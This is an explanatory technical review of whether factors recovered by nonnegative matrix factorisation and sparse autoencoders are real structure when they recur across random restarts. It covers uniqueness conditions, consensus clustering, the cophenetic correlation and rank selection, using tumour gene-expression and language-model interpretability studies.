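# Stability of factorisation solutions across random restarts as evidence of real structure

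## What would make a recovered factor real?

Matrix factorisation methods split a table of measurements into a few recurring patterns, or factors, and record how strongly each factor is present in each sample. By the 1990s, chemists and remote-sensing researchers were using them to separate mixed materials. Biologists later used them to sort tumours by gene activity, and in recent years a close relative, the sparse autoencoder, has become a common way to examine the inside of language models. Many of these methods start from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different factors. Analysts therefore repeat the run many times and trust the factors that keep reappearing. Whether that trust is justified depends on what "real" means and on how often a spurious factor would also reappear.

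### Factoring a data matrix

Some cameras on aircraft and satellites record the light from each patch of ground at 100 to 200 wavelengths. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, takes the case of a patch that is 30% grass and 70% road. Its spectrum is roughly 0.3 times the spectrum of grass plus 0.7 times the spectrum of road. Now suppose that nobody knows which materials are in the picture. An analyst puts the spectrum of each pixel into a column of a matrix X and looks for two smaller matrices, neither with any negative entry, such that

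X ≈ WH.

In nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), each column of W is a factor, ideally the spectrum of one material. Each column of H lists the strengths of the factors in one pixel, such as 0.3 and 0.7. A loss function measures how far WH is from the data X, usually as the sum of squared differences between their entries. The algorithm adjusts W and H step by step to reduce this loss.

Because no entry is negative, factors can only add up, and one cannot cancel part of another. The factors therefore tend to look like parts of things. Gillis factorises 2,429 photographs of faces with 49 factors and obtains images of eyes, noses and lips. The method is also used on gene activity. Devarajan (2008), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describes matrices with thousands of genes as rows and usually fewer than 100 tissue samples as columns. Each factor is a "metagene", a weighted combination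 of genes, and the matching row of H gives how strongly each sample expresses it.

The analyst has to choose the number of factors, the rank k, before the run. Gillis lists the usual ways to choose it: trial and error, checking how quickly the singular values of X fall off (a rough gauge of how many patterns account for most of the data), or using an expert's guess at how many materials the scene contains. The run returns k factors whether or not the data contain k real components.

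Finding the best W and H is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every matrix. Practical algorithms instead hold H fixed and improve W, then hold W fixed and improve H, and repeat until the loss stops falling. The simplest way to start is to fill both matrices with random numbers, and the solution can depend on those numbers. Gillis mentions trying several starts and keeping the solution with the lowest loss. Treating agreement between the solutions as evidence of real structure needs a different justification.

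Some disagreements between runs are harmless. The product of W and H stays the same if road is listed first and grass second in both matrices. It also stays the same if every entry of the grass spectrum is doubled and the grass strengths are halved, so that 0.3 becomes 0.15. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, call reordering and rescaling unavoidable but inconsequential in most applications. Any comparison of two runs has to ignore differences in order and scale.

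### Sparse autoencoders as factorisations

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, its state for each token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, this vector has 512 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This can work because few features are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that, if so, one might recover the directions by looking for a large set of them such that any activation vector can be rebuilt from just a few.

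A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder adds up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b,

where b is a constant offset. The directions d₁ to dₘ are the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the offset together to reduce the reconstruction error.

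The variants differ mainly in how they force most strengths to zero. The older design passes the encoder's output through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty, a constant times the sum of the strengths, to the loss. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that this penalty also shrinks strengths that should stay large. They use TopK instead, which keeps the k largest strengths for each input, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. (In NMF, k instead means the total number of factors.) Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also use three other designs: BatchTopK, which keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of inputs; HierarchicalTopK, which trains one autoencoder for several levels of sparsity; and JumpReLU, which learns a separate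 threshold for each feature.

For many inputs at once, with the activation vectors as the columns of A, the model is A ≈ DZ plus the offset, where D takes the place of W and Z that of H. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on vision models, treats the method as a factorisation in which a neural network computes the strengths from the data. This differs from NMF, whose algorithm can set each strength separately. The method also differs from NMF in that its directions may have negative entries, though its strengths are nonnegative.

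The largest difference is in the number of factors. NMF normally uses far fewer factors than the data have dimensions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders with 8,192 features for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations of GPT-4. With so many directions available, a close fit alone is little evidence of real structure. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction wherever there is data, and would contain no structure.

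The order of features in a dictionary is as arbitrary as the order of factors in NMF. Rescaling is less of a problem because standard training fixes the length of every direction at one.

### Four senses of "real"

A restart is a new run on the same data with the same settings and different random starting values. A number called the seed sets those values. The seed can also determine the order of a network's training data, but Lim and colleagues kept that order constant, as did Paulo and Belrose (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. When the order is constant, any difference between two runs comes from the starting values. A factor that appears in both runs has therefore been shown to survive only a change in those values.

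Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, used restarts to decide which groupings of tumour samples were meaningful, but not every reproducible grouping in their leukemia data had a clear biological meaning. The data recorded the activity of 5,000 genes in 38 bone marrow samples. For each rank they ran NMF 50 times and assigned every sample to its strongest factor. At rank 2 the runs agreed on a division that almost exactly matched the two main types of acute leukemia, lymphoblastic and myelogenous. At rank 3 the lymphoblastic samples divided into their B-cell and T-cell forms. At rank 4 another reproducible class appeared, but Brunet and colleagues wrote that its biological significance was unclear.

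That fourth class is certainly real in the narrowest sense, as a property of the loss function on this dataset. The algorithm tends to find it when run on these 38 samples at rank 4. Restarts test this directly, but they sample only the solutions where one algorithm stops, which may not include all the good solutions or even the best one.

A doctor would want to know whether the class exists among leukemia patients in general, and 50 runs on the same 38 samples cannot test that. If three or four unusual patients produced the class, they were present in every run. Detecting this would require other patients, or at least a different selection of these. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines stability with respect to the population. It calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent trainings, given unlimited data from one distribution,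 arrive at nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths, apart from order and sign. Restarting on one fixed dataset is a weaker check. The gap is probably smaller with a language model, where the training text can run to billions of tokens, than with 38 samples, though the choice of text still matters.

"Real" can also mean that the factor belongs to the process that generated the data. Fu and colleagues use the word identifiability for this, meaning that some true W and H produced X and the method recovers them up to reordering and rescaling. Theorems give the conditions under which this is possible. The two main leukemias have outside evidence, because pathologists had distinguished them before anyone factorised the matrix. Yet the factorisation consistently grouped two lymphoblastic samples with the myelogenous ones. Brunet and colleagues name a wrong diagnosis as one possible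 explanation, but the factorisation may equally have been wrong. Another thousand restarts would not help to decide, since they would group the two samples the same way again.

With language models there is usually no diagnosis to compare against. Nelson and colleagues accept that nobody can check a dictionary against the true concepts, because nobody has access to them. They study agreement between runs because it is measurable, and describe it as a prerequisite for recovering the truth. This must be right for the dictionary as a whole, because two substantially different dictionaries cannot both be the true one. But an individual feature that fails to recur may still be real, because one run can find something that others miss.

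In a neural network, a feature may also be real in the sense that the network computes with it, which has no close counterpart in a table of tumour samples. The process that generates the activations can differ from the network's computation, because a regularity in the text may leave a direction in the activations that no later layer uses. Cunningham and colleagues make the two sound like one thing when they model activations as sums of unknown "ground truth network features". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates them by grading claims on a scale from a feature's presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation, and it requires an intervention for claims near the top.

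Cunningham and colleagues carried out interventions of this kind. When they removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the model mainly became less likely to predict a following "s". In another experiment, they took a sentence in which Alice gives Bob a snack, replaced some feature strengths with those from a version that named Vanessa instead, and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards the new name. A restart involves no such intervention, because it retrains the autoencoder without changing anything in the language model.

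Paulo and Belrose argued from instability. They reasoned that if SAEs uncovered the one true list of features a model uses, the list should not depend on the seed. Because it did, they concluded that an SAE offers a useful decomposition of the activations, not a universal list of what the model "truly" uses. The inference is sound, but agreement between the lists would not have shown that the model uses any of the features on them.

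### Stability as evidence

A restart can still bear on a claim that it does not test directly. How strongly it does so depends on a ratio: the share of real factors that are stable, divided by the share of artefacts that are stable. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds that a stable factor is real = odds beforehand × P(stable | real) / P(stable | artefact).

In an invented case, 500 of 1,000 factors are real and 500 are artefacts, and 450 of the real ones (90%) are stable. If 60% of the artefacts are stable too, that adds 300 stable factors, so a stable factor is real with probability 450/750, or 60%, which is only a little higher than the 50% the analyst began with. If only 5% of the artefacts are stable, that adds 25, and the probability is 450/475, or about 95%. Real factors are 1.5 times as likely as artefacts to be stable in the first scenario and 18 times as likely in the second,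 and this difference comes entirely from the artefacts.

In the poor case, even if every real factor came back in every run, the probability that a stable factor is real would rise only from 60% to 62.5%. The starting odds matter much more. Suppose that only one factor in ten is real, which could easily happen when an analyst has asked for too many. A stable factor then has a 14% probability of being real if 60% of artefacts are stable, and a 67% probability if 5% are.

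Agreeing restarts also can't be counted as independent pieces of evidence, because they share their data, settings and algorithm. If something in the data causes an artefact, it causes it in every run. It would therefore be wrong to multiply even odds by 1.5 for each of ten agreeing runs, which would give almost 58 to 1. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on identical data. This measures very precisely how often each feature returns, but not how often a feature of no significance would return.

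That last rate also depends on what "real" means. If an artefact is an accident of the starting values, it will seldom recur, so stability is strong evidence that a factor is not this kind of artefact. If it is a quirk of 38 patients, or a direction that the network never uses, there is no general reason for it to be less stable than a real factor. When the two rates are equal, their ratio is 1 and stability is not evidence either way. Estimating the rate requires running the method on cases where the answer is known, such as null data built to lack the structure in question.

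## Why do repeated runs of the same factorisation disagree?

Two runs on the same data can end with different factors for three reasons. A run may reach a poor local minimum, where no small change to the matrices W and H improves the fit, although a very different pair would fit better. A run may stop before it reaches any minimum. Or both runs may reach the best possible fit with different factors, because several sets of factors fit the data equally well. Better algorithms and longer runs can deal with the first two problems but not the third, which results from the model and the data together.

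### Poor minima and unfinished runs

The standard NMF updates guarantee only a local minimum, as Devarajan notes, and can be slow to reach it, so runs stopped after a fixed number of steps may not have converged. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained several designs on the activations of Pythia-160M and compared the dictionaries from different seeds during training. The dictionaries grew steadily more alike, and for some designs, including BatchTopK, agreement was still rising after 250,000 steps. Some of the disagreement after a shorter training run is therefore temporary. Neither Devarajan nor Song and colleagues measure how much of the disagreement comes from unfinished runs and how much from different local minima.

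Comparing the final losses helps to distinguish the causes. If one run ends with a clearly higher loss than another, it has missed the best solution. If continuing that run lowers the loss, it had stopped too early; otherwise, it is probably in a poor minimum. When two runs reach the same loss with different factors, there are probably several equally good solutions. These causes are harder to distinguish when the data are noisy, because many solutions may fit almost equally well. The optimiser then progresses slowly between them, and runs stop at different points.

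Poor minima can also make a factor look stable. If most starting points lead to the same poor minimum, its factors will recur in most runs and the better solution will appear in only a few. In one experiment in *Theorems on Positive Data*, Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008) ran NMF from 100 starting points and kept the solution with the lowest loss, however often it occurred. An analyst who keeps the most frequent solution instead could end up with different factors.

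### Several exact solutions

A matrix with four entries is enough to produce a tie. Let

X = [[2, 1], [1, 2]],

where each inner bracket is a row and each column is a sample. The samples are then (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the analyst wants two factors. One exact solution is W = I, H = X, where I is the identity matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Its factors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both samples are mixtures of them. Another exact solution is W = X, H = I. Here the samples themselves are the factors, and neither sample is a mixture. If these were two pixels in an aerial photograph, one solution would describe two patches of mixed ground and the other two patches of pure material.

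There is a continuous range of solutions between them. For any t from 0 to 0.5,

W = [[1, t], [t, 1]] and H = 1/(1 − t²) × [[2 − t, 1 − 2t], [1 − 2t, 2 − t]]

multiply to give exactly X. Beyond t = 0.5 the entry 1 − 2t turns negative, and NMF does not allow that. At t = 0 this is the solution W = I. At t = 0.5, W is half of X, which is the solution W = X after rescaling. The loss is zero throughout, so an algorithm stops at whichever of these solutions it reaches first, and that depends on where it started.

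The factor (1, 0) from one end of the range and its counterpart (2, 1) from the other have a cosine of 2/√5, or about 0.894. Some studies of sparse autoencoders use a cutoff of 0.7 to count two features as the same, so these two factors would count as the same even though the samples are pure in one solution and mixed in the other.

In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden (2003) give a geometric picture of the tie. Each sample is a point, and each factor is a ray from the origin. Nonnegative combinations of the factors fill the cone between the rays, so a factorisation is exact when this cone contains every sample. The cone must also lie inside the region where all coordinates are nonnegative. In the example, the samples lie at angles of about 27 and 63 degrees from the horizontal axis, so one factor can lie anywhere from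 0 to 27 degrees and the other anywhere from 63 to 90.

If the data also included two pure samples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which lie at 0 and 90 degrees, the cone would have to fill the whole quadrant and W would have to equal I, apart from order and scale. If only (1, 0) were added, one factor would have to lie at 0 degrees, but the other could lie anywhere between 63 and 90. Restarts would then return one stable factor and one unstable one. A factorisation has *partial identifiability* when the data determine some factors but not others.

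Runs can also disagree because the analyst has chosen too many factors. If the data include both pure samples and the rank is 3 instead of 2, two of the factors must still be (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the third can point anywhere in the quadrant. The uniqueness theorems for NMF generally assume that the analyst has chosen the right rank.

### What uniqueness requires of nonnegative data

Donoho and Stodden proved that NMF recovers the true parts of a set of images under two conditions. The first, separability, is that every part has a pixel that lights up only when that part is present. In gene data, the equivalent would be a marker gene for each factor. The second condition is that the images show the parts in every possible combination.

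One test used 256 drawings of a figure with a torso and four limbs. Each limb takes one of four positions, which makes 16 limb parts, and the drawings cover all 256 combinations. NMF recovered the 16 parts but left traces of the torso in several of them. Every drawing contains the torso and exactly one position of each limb, so a factorisation can attach the torso to all four positions of any one limb and still reproduce every drawing exactly. Genes that are active at a similar level in every tumour sample could cause the same ambiguity.

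Later work often applies the term separability to the samples instead, meaning that each factor has a pure sample, one that contains no other factor. Pure samples alone do not make plain NMF unique. In the solution W = X, H = I above, every sample is pure, yet W = I fits equally well. The solution is unique if both matrices are separable, so that every factor has a marker measurement as well as a pure sample. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls this requirement rather strong and says that most data sets do not meet it. *Iterative Geometric Structure Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Scheme for Bulk Tissue RNA-seq*, a work on separating the gene activity of mixed tissue, also calls it too strong in practice, especially for noisy data.

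Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014), in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, replaced separability with a weaker condition, now called "sufficiently scattered". Suppose there are three materials and their strengths in each sample add up to one. Every sample is then a point in a triangle with the pure materials at the corners. Separability requires a sample at each corner. The weaker condition requires only that the polygon around the samples contains the circle that touches all three sides of the triangle, with a little room to spare. A point on a side is a sample with one material missing, so the data need no pure samples, but each material must be absent from some samples. If W also meets this condition across the measurements, the factorisation is unique.

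Huang (2016), in *Constrained Matrix and Tensor Factorization*, works through a case that shows how much mixing this allows. There are three factors, six samples and six measurements. Each sample contains two of the factors, one with strength 1 and the other with strength ω, and W has the same pattern. The factorisation is unique if and only if ω is below 0.5, so that the weaker factor makes up less than a third of the sample. At ω = 0.5 a second exact solution appears, and its factors match the originals with a cosine of only 0.8. Laurberg and colleagues studied the same matrices and pointed out that at ω = 0.3 the solution is unique even though the data contain no zeros. The zeros have to be in the factors and the strengths.

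Huang also proved a simpler necessary condition for uniqueness. For any two factors A and B, some sample must contain A without B, and some measurement must register A without B. Every solution of the two-by-two example fails this condition. When W = I, for instance, both samples contain both factors.

In practice, analysts can seldom confirm that a solution is unique. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami showed that checking the scattered condition is NP-complete, so there is no known efficient way to check it for many factors. Sparse factors suggest that a solution is unique but do not prove it. Huang generated random matrices W and H with 30 factors, set between 20% and 50% of their entries to zero, multiplied them, and recovered the originals almost exactly in 100 trials at each level of sparsity. However, the zeros were placed at random and the data had no noise, so the result may not hold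 for biological data, where factors overlap more systematically.

The exact theorems do not apply directly to noisy data, but Laurberg and colleagues proved that if the noise-free data have a unique factorisation, sufficiently small noise moves the best-fitting factors only slightly. The theorem does not specify how small the noise must be for a given dataset, and it concerns the best fit, which a single run may not find.

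An analyst can also get a unique answer by adding a rule for choosing among exact solutions. Fu and colleagues stress that the same data can have a unique solution under one rule and many under another. A common rule picks the factors that enclose the samples most tightly, known as the minimum-volume solution. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) instead picks the most widely spread strengths, which is equivalent for noise-free data. Both rules require only the strengths, not W, to be sufficiently scattered.

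Such a rule can also make every run agree on the wrong answer. In the two-by-two example, with the columns scaled to add up to one, minimum volume always selects W = X, which is wrong if the true factors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The theorem still holds, because it requires the true strengths to be well scattered and here they are not. But the algorithm returns the strengths H = I, which are as scattered as possible, so inspecting the output would not reveal the error.

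Fu and colleagues compared two methods for extracting five topics from 1,683 news articles. AnchorFree, which has a uniqueness guarantee, returned topics that clearly matched five stories, including a strike at General Motors and a space shuttle mission. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known guarantee, spread the words of a White House scandal over several topics, as would happen if its topics were mixtures of the true factors. But the two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not show that non-uniqueness caused the mixing.

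### What uniqueness requires of a sparse dictionary

The NMF conditions do not apply to sparse autoencoders, whose directions can have negative entries and usually outnumber the dimensions of the data. Without another restriction, in this case sparsity, infinitely many dictionaries would fit. Below, k is the number of features that may be active in one input.

The basic requirement, called the spark condition, is that two different lists of strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same activation vector. This holds exactly when any 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. Three different directions in a plane satisfy the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because any two of them can produce any point in the plane. In general 2k cannot exceed the number of dimensions, but within that limit nearly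 all randomly chosen dictionaries satisfy the condition.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the samples are varied enough, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with k active features per sample is the true one, up to order and scale. For example, when k = 2, samples that combine features 1 and 2 all lie in the plane spanned by their directions, d₁ and d₂. Another dictionary of the same size has a limited number of feature pairs, so with enough of these samples it must use the same pair for several of them, and that pair must span the same plane. The same is true of every other pair of true features. The plane of d₁ and d₂ meets the plane of d₁ and d₃ only along d₁, so the other dictionary can reproduce all the planes only if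 it has a feature along each of the true directions.

This argument needs samples from every possible combination of k features. In the version of the theorem with randomly drawn strengths, k + 1 samples from each combination are enough. Song and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 features and trained on 500 million tokens. For a dictionary of that size, even three active features per sample would require about 2.9 trillion samples.

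### Do trained autoencoders meet the conditions?

Song and colleagues adapt Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK autoencoders and argue that training pushes the autoencoders towards meeting the theorem's conditions: exact sparsity, zero reconstruction error on data with enough coverage, and a dictionary that meets the spark condition. If two runs met all of these conditions, their dictionaries would have to match. The original theorem is sound, but there are problems with applying it to language models.

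TopK ensures that each reconstruction uses at most k features, but not that the activations themselves are sums of k directions, and the number of features a token needs may well vary. Real autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. The theorem covers only exact reconstruction, so it doesn't limit how much two dictionaries can differ when both leave a small error. Hillar and Sommer left the noisy case to future work, although they cite experiments in which recovery succeeded despite measurement errors. Nearly parallel directions are a particular worry because they can satisfy the spark condition and still be almost impossible to tell apart when there is any error.

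The data may also cover too few combinations of features. The theorem that Song and colleagues adapt is stricter than the random version, and with three active features out of 16,384, its guarantee calls for about 10²⁴ samples. These figures are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer's experiments with moderate compression suggest that less data is enough. But more text would not supply every combination, because a feature for French legal prose may never occur together with one for baseball scores and one for Python indentation.

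The weakest step is Song and colleagues' derivation of the spark condition from what they call the round-trip property. This property means that decoding any list of at most k strengths and then encoding the result returns the same list. Suppose k = 2 and a single feature is active with strength 1, so the activation vector is that feature's direction. The encoder in their proof takes the cosine of this vector with every direction and keeps the two largest in absolute value. If any other direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the active one, the encoder returns a second feature that was not in the list. The property therefore holds only if all the directions are at right angles to one another. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can meet this condition, not 16,384.

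Giving the encoder its own weights, as real autoencoders do, does not solve this. When two features are active, the encoder has to return the strength of each regardless of the strength of the other, so its weights for each feature must be orthogonal to every other feature's direction. This is also impossible with more features than dimensions. The argument that training enforces the spark condition therefore fails, although the dictionary may still meet the condition, since most dictionaries do when k is small enough.

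Even if every condition held, training might not find the unique solution. Hillar and Sommer leave open the question of when dictionary learning converges, and Huang notes that constraints such as nonnegativity and sparsity can make a solution unique but also make an easy problem NP-hard. Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoders came close to the true dictionary on synthetic data that matched the theorem's assumptions. On Pythia-160M, dictionaries from different seeds had an average matched cosine of about 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. We cannot tell from the theorem whether the runs disagreed because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well or because they missed a single best dictionary.

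## How do consensus clustering and the cophenetic correlation score agreement between runs?

Brunet and colleagues compared how 50 runs of NMF grouped the samples, rather than comparing the factors themselves. The order of the factors is arbitrary, but it does not affect whether two samples fall into the same group. The method grew out of earlier work at the same institute, in which the runs differed in their data as well as their starting values.

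### Consensus clustering by resampling

Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, wanted to know whether clusters found in a small set of tissue samples would persist if the samples changed. They reasoned that if the patients come from distinct sub-populations, another draw from the same sub-populations should produce similar clusters. Clusters that persist are therefore more likely to be real structure. New patients are hard to find, so the researchers simulated a new draw by leaving out some of the existing patients.

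Each round draws 80% of the samples at random, and a clustering algorithm divides them into K clusters. After 500 rounds, the analyst counts, for each pair of samples, the rounds that included both and the rounds that put both in the same cluster. The pair's entry in the consensus matrix is the second count divided by the first. Each entry is based on more than 300 rounds. Monti and colleagues decided against the bootstrap, which draws samples with replacement, because several copies of one sample can form a cluster of their own.

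If every entry in the consensus matrix is 0 or 1, the clusters were the same in every run. To choose K, Monti and colleagues plotted the share of entries at or below each value between 0 and 1, and measured the area under this curve. Adding a real cluster increases the area substantially, because more pairs of samples are never grouped together. A spurious cluster is unstable, so it mostly produces entries between 0 and 1 and the area barely increases. They chose the largest K that still increased the area substantially.

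They advised against using this rule alone. In 248 leukemia samples with six known subtypes, the rule suggested five clusters, while coloured plots of the matrices showed six. The cleanest division came at K = 7, where six clusters matched the subtypes almost perfectly and the seventh contained a single outlier.

### From subsamples to restarts

Brunet and colleagues kept the consensus matrix but ran NMF on all the samples every time and changed only the random start. Monti and colleagues' argument about a new draw of patients therefore does not apply to this version.

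Suppose that four samples (A, B, C and D) are factorised at rank 2 in ten runs. In each run, every sample is assigned to the factor with the largest strength in that sample's column of H. In this example, eight runs group the samples as AB and CD, and the other two group them as ABC and D.

Each run then gives a connectivity matrix, with a 1 for every pair of samples in the same group and a 0 for all other pairs. Averaging the ten connectivity matrices gives the consensus matrix, and subtracting each entry from 1 turns it into a distance. The values in the last column of the table are calculated from a tree.

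| Pair | Runs together | Consensus | Distance | Distance in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C, D | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A, C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B, C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B, D | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Average-linkage clustering builds the tree by repeatedly joining the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one member in each. A and B join first, at height 0. C is 0.8 from the pair AB and 0.2 from D, so C and D join next, at height 0.2. The two pairs then join at height (0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.9. The cophenetic distance between two samples is the height at which the tree first joins them.

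The cophenetic correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the last two columns. Both have a mean of 3.8/6, or about 0.633. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.913 for the distances and 0.873 for the tree distances, and the products of the two deviations add up to 0.873. The coefficient is therefore

0.873 / √(0.913 × 0.873) ≈ 0.978.

A fifth of the runs put C in the other group, yet the coefficient is only 0.022 below 1. If the runs had split five to five over where to put C, it would still be 0.80 or 0.87, depending on which of two equally close pairs of groups the tree joins first.

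The cophenetic correlation coefficient measures how well a tree reproduces the distances between samples. *Cluster Analysis of Educational Data* (2015) explains it this way and gives the formula for clustering in general. When all runs agree, a tree reproduces the distances exactly and the coefficient is 1. The coefficient can also be 1 when runs disagree, although Brunet and colleagues state that it is below 1 when the entries of the consensus matrix are scattered between 0 and 1. Suppose six samples form three tight pairs and the analyst asks for rank 2, so two of the pairs must share a group. If each of the three possible mergers occurs in a third of the runs, the distance is 0 within a pair and 2/3 between samples from different pairs. A tree fits these distances perfectly, so the coefficient is 1 even though no grouping occurs in more than a third of the runs.

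*Sparse non-negative matrix factorizations via alternating non-negativity-constrained least squares for microarray data* (Kim and Park, 2007) defines a score without this fault. This score, the dispersion coefficient, is the average of 4(c − ½)² over all entries c of the consensus matrix, including the diagonal. An entry of 0 or 1 contributes 1, and an entry of 0.5 contributes nothing. In the four-sample case, ten of the 16 entries contribute 1 each and the other six contribute 0.36 each, so the score is 12.16/16 = 0.76. For the three pairs, it is 0.41.

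### Results on three sets of tumours

Brunet and colleagues tried the method on three datasets for which pathologists had already named the tumour types.

| Data | Samples | Runs per rank | Ranks tested | Ranks judged stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia | 38 | 50 | 2 to 5 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Medulloblastoma | 34 | 50 | 2 to 7 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Central nervous system tumours | 34 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 4 at most |

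The stable but unexplained fourth leukemia class came from the B-cell patients splitting into two groups, one of 11 patients and one of seven plus a myelogenous sample. Monti and colleagues had earlier applied consensus clustering by subsampling to the same dataset and obtained five clusters with one algorithm and four with another. In both cases the extra clusters were subdivisions of the B-cell type. They had kept only genes that distinguished the three known types, which should have favoured three clusters.

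They suggested that the subdivisions may be biologically meaningful, since acute lymphoblastic leukemia is accepted to have further subtypes. But in the five-cluster solution, two of the three B-cell clusters contained only four patients each. An 80% subsample usually includes at least three of the four, so even subsampling is a weak test of whether such a small group would reappear among new patients.

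The dataset contained 25 classic and nine desmoplastic medulloblastomas, which are childhood brain tumours. Neither hierarchical clustering nor self-organising maps, which also use random starts, separated the two types. NMF at rank 5 put seven of the nine desmoplastic tumours in one class that contained almost nothing else. The coefficient dropped steeply after rank 5, and Brunet and colleagues argue that this drop would have drawn attention to the clustering even if nobody had known the biology. However, the test was not fully blind, because they chose between two versions of the NMF loss and used the one that captured a subclass in these data that the other missed.

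The stable division at rank 2 does not match the two known types that pathologists see under the microscope. Yang and Seoighe (2016), in *Impact of the Choice of Normalization Method on Molecular Cancer Class Discovery*, ran a modified version of the method 100 times on the same tumours at rank 2. All 100 runs had the same accuracy against the known types, 61.8%, which is lower than the 73.5% they would have got by calling every tumour classic. The division may reflect some other difference between the tumours.

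The third dataset contained ten medulloblastomas, ten malignant gliomas, ten rhabdoid tumours and four samples of normal tissue. At rank 4 the coefficient was high, and all but two samples were in the right group. Self-organising maps were most stable with three clusters and grouped the normal tissue with the gliomas. However, Brunet and colleagues had left out eight samples of a fourth tumour type because these had not formed a distinct class in earlier work. Monti and colleagues included that type, which made five classes with the normal tissue. Their method found the correct number of clusters, but the clusters matched the classes only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.55 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance). A method can therefore estimate the number of groups well and still misplace many samples.

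### Reading a rank off the curve

Brunet and colleagues recommend choosing ranks at which the coefficient "begins to fall". This advice has led to different choices of rank on their own leukemia data. *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* (Gaujoux and Seoighe, 2010) repeated the analysis with 50 runs per rank. The coefficient was exactly 1 at rank 2, somewhat lower at ranks 3 and 4, and much lower at rank 5. An analyst who stops at the first decrease would choose rank 2, and one who waits for the large drop would choose rank 4. According to Gaujoux and Seoighe, Brunet and colleagues selected rank 3 because its classes matched the known types. Devarajan used 200 runs per rank and saw the sharp fall directly after rank 2.

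The medulloblastoma curve is even harder to interpret, because the cophenetic correlation falls at rank 4 and recovers at rank 5. A researcher who stopped at the first fall would have missed rank 5, which separated the desmoplastic tumours.

Other authors have changed the rule. *Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes the rule as looking for a steep drop in the cophenetic coefficient. *Correlation between Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes using non-negative matrix factorization* takes the rank with the highest coefficient, which for the leukemia data would be 2. Kim and Park choose the rank with the highest dispersion coefficient. But when they ran a sparse version of NMF 30 times per rank on the central nervous system tumours, the consensus matrix was perfect at ranks 2, 3 and 4. Their rule could not choose among the three, so they took the drop between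 ranks 4 and 5 as a sign of four clusters.

Both scores become less useful over a wide range of ranks. Tunnell, DeBruine and Carrier (2024), in *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, found that the cophenetic correlation behaved erratically on all their datasets beyond the low ranks of the original study. They also point out that the drop used to choose a rank is often tiny, and that how steep it looks depends on how many ranks are plotted.

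The dispersion coefficient had a different problem, because it generally rose with rank after an initial drop. Chance might explain the rise. If runs assigned samples at random to k equally large groups, two samples would be grouped together in 1/k of the runs, and their entry in the consensus matrix would contribute (1 − 2/k)² to the average. That is 0 at rank 2 but 0.64 at rank 10. At high ranks, even random assignment separates most pairs in most runs, and the score counts this as agreement. Choosing the rank with the highest coefficient can therefore mean choosing the highest rank plotted.

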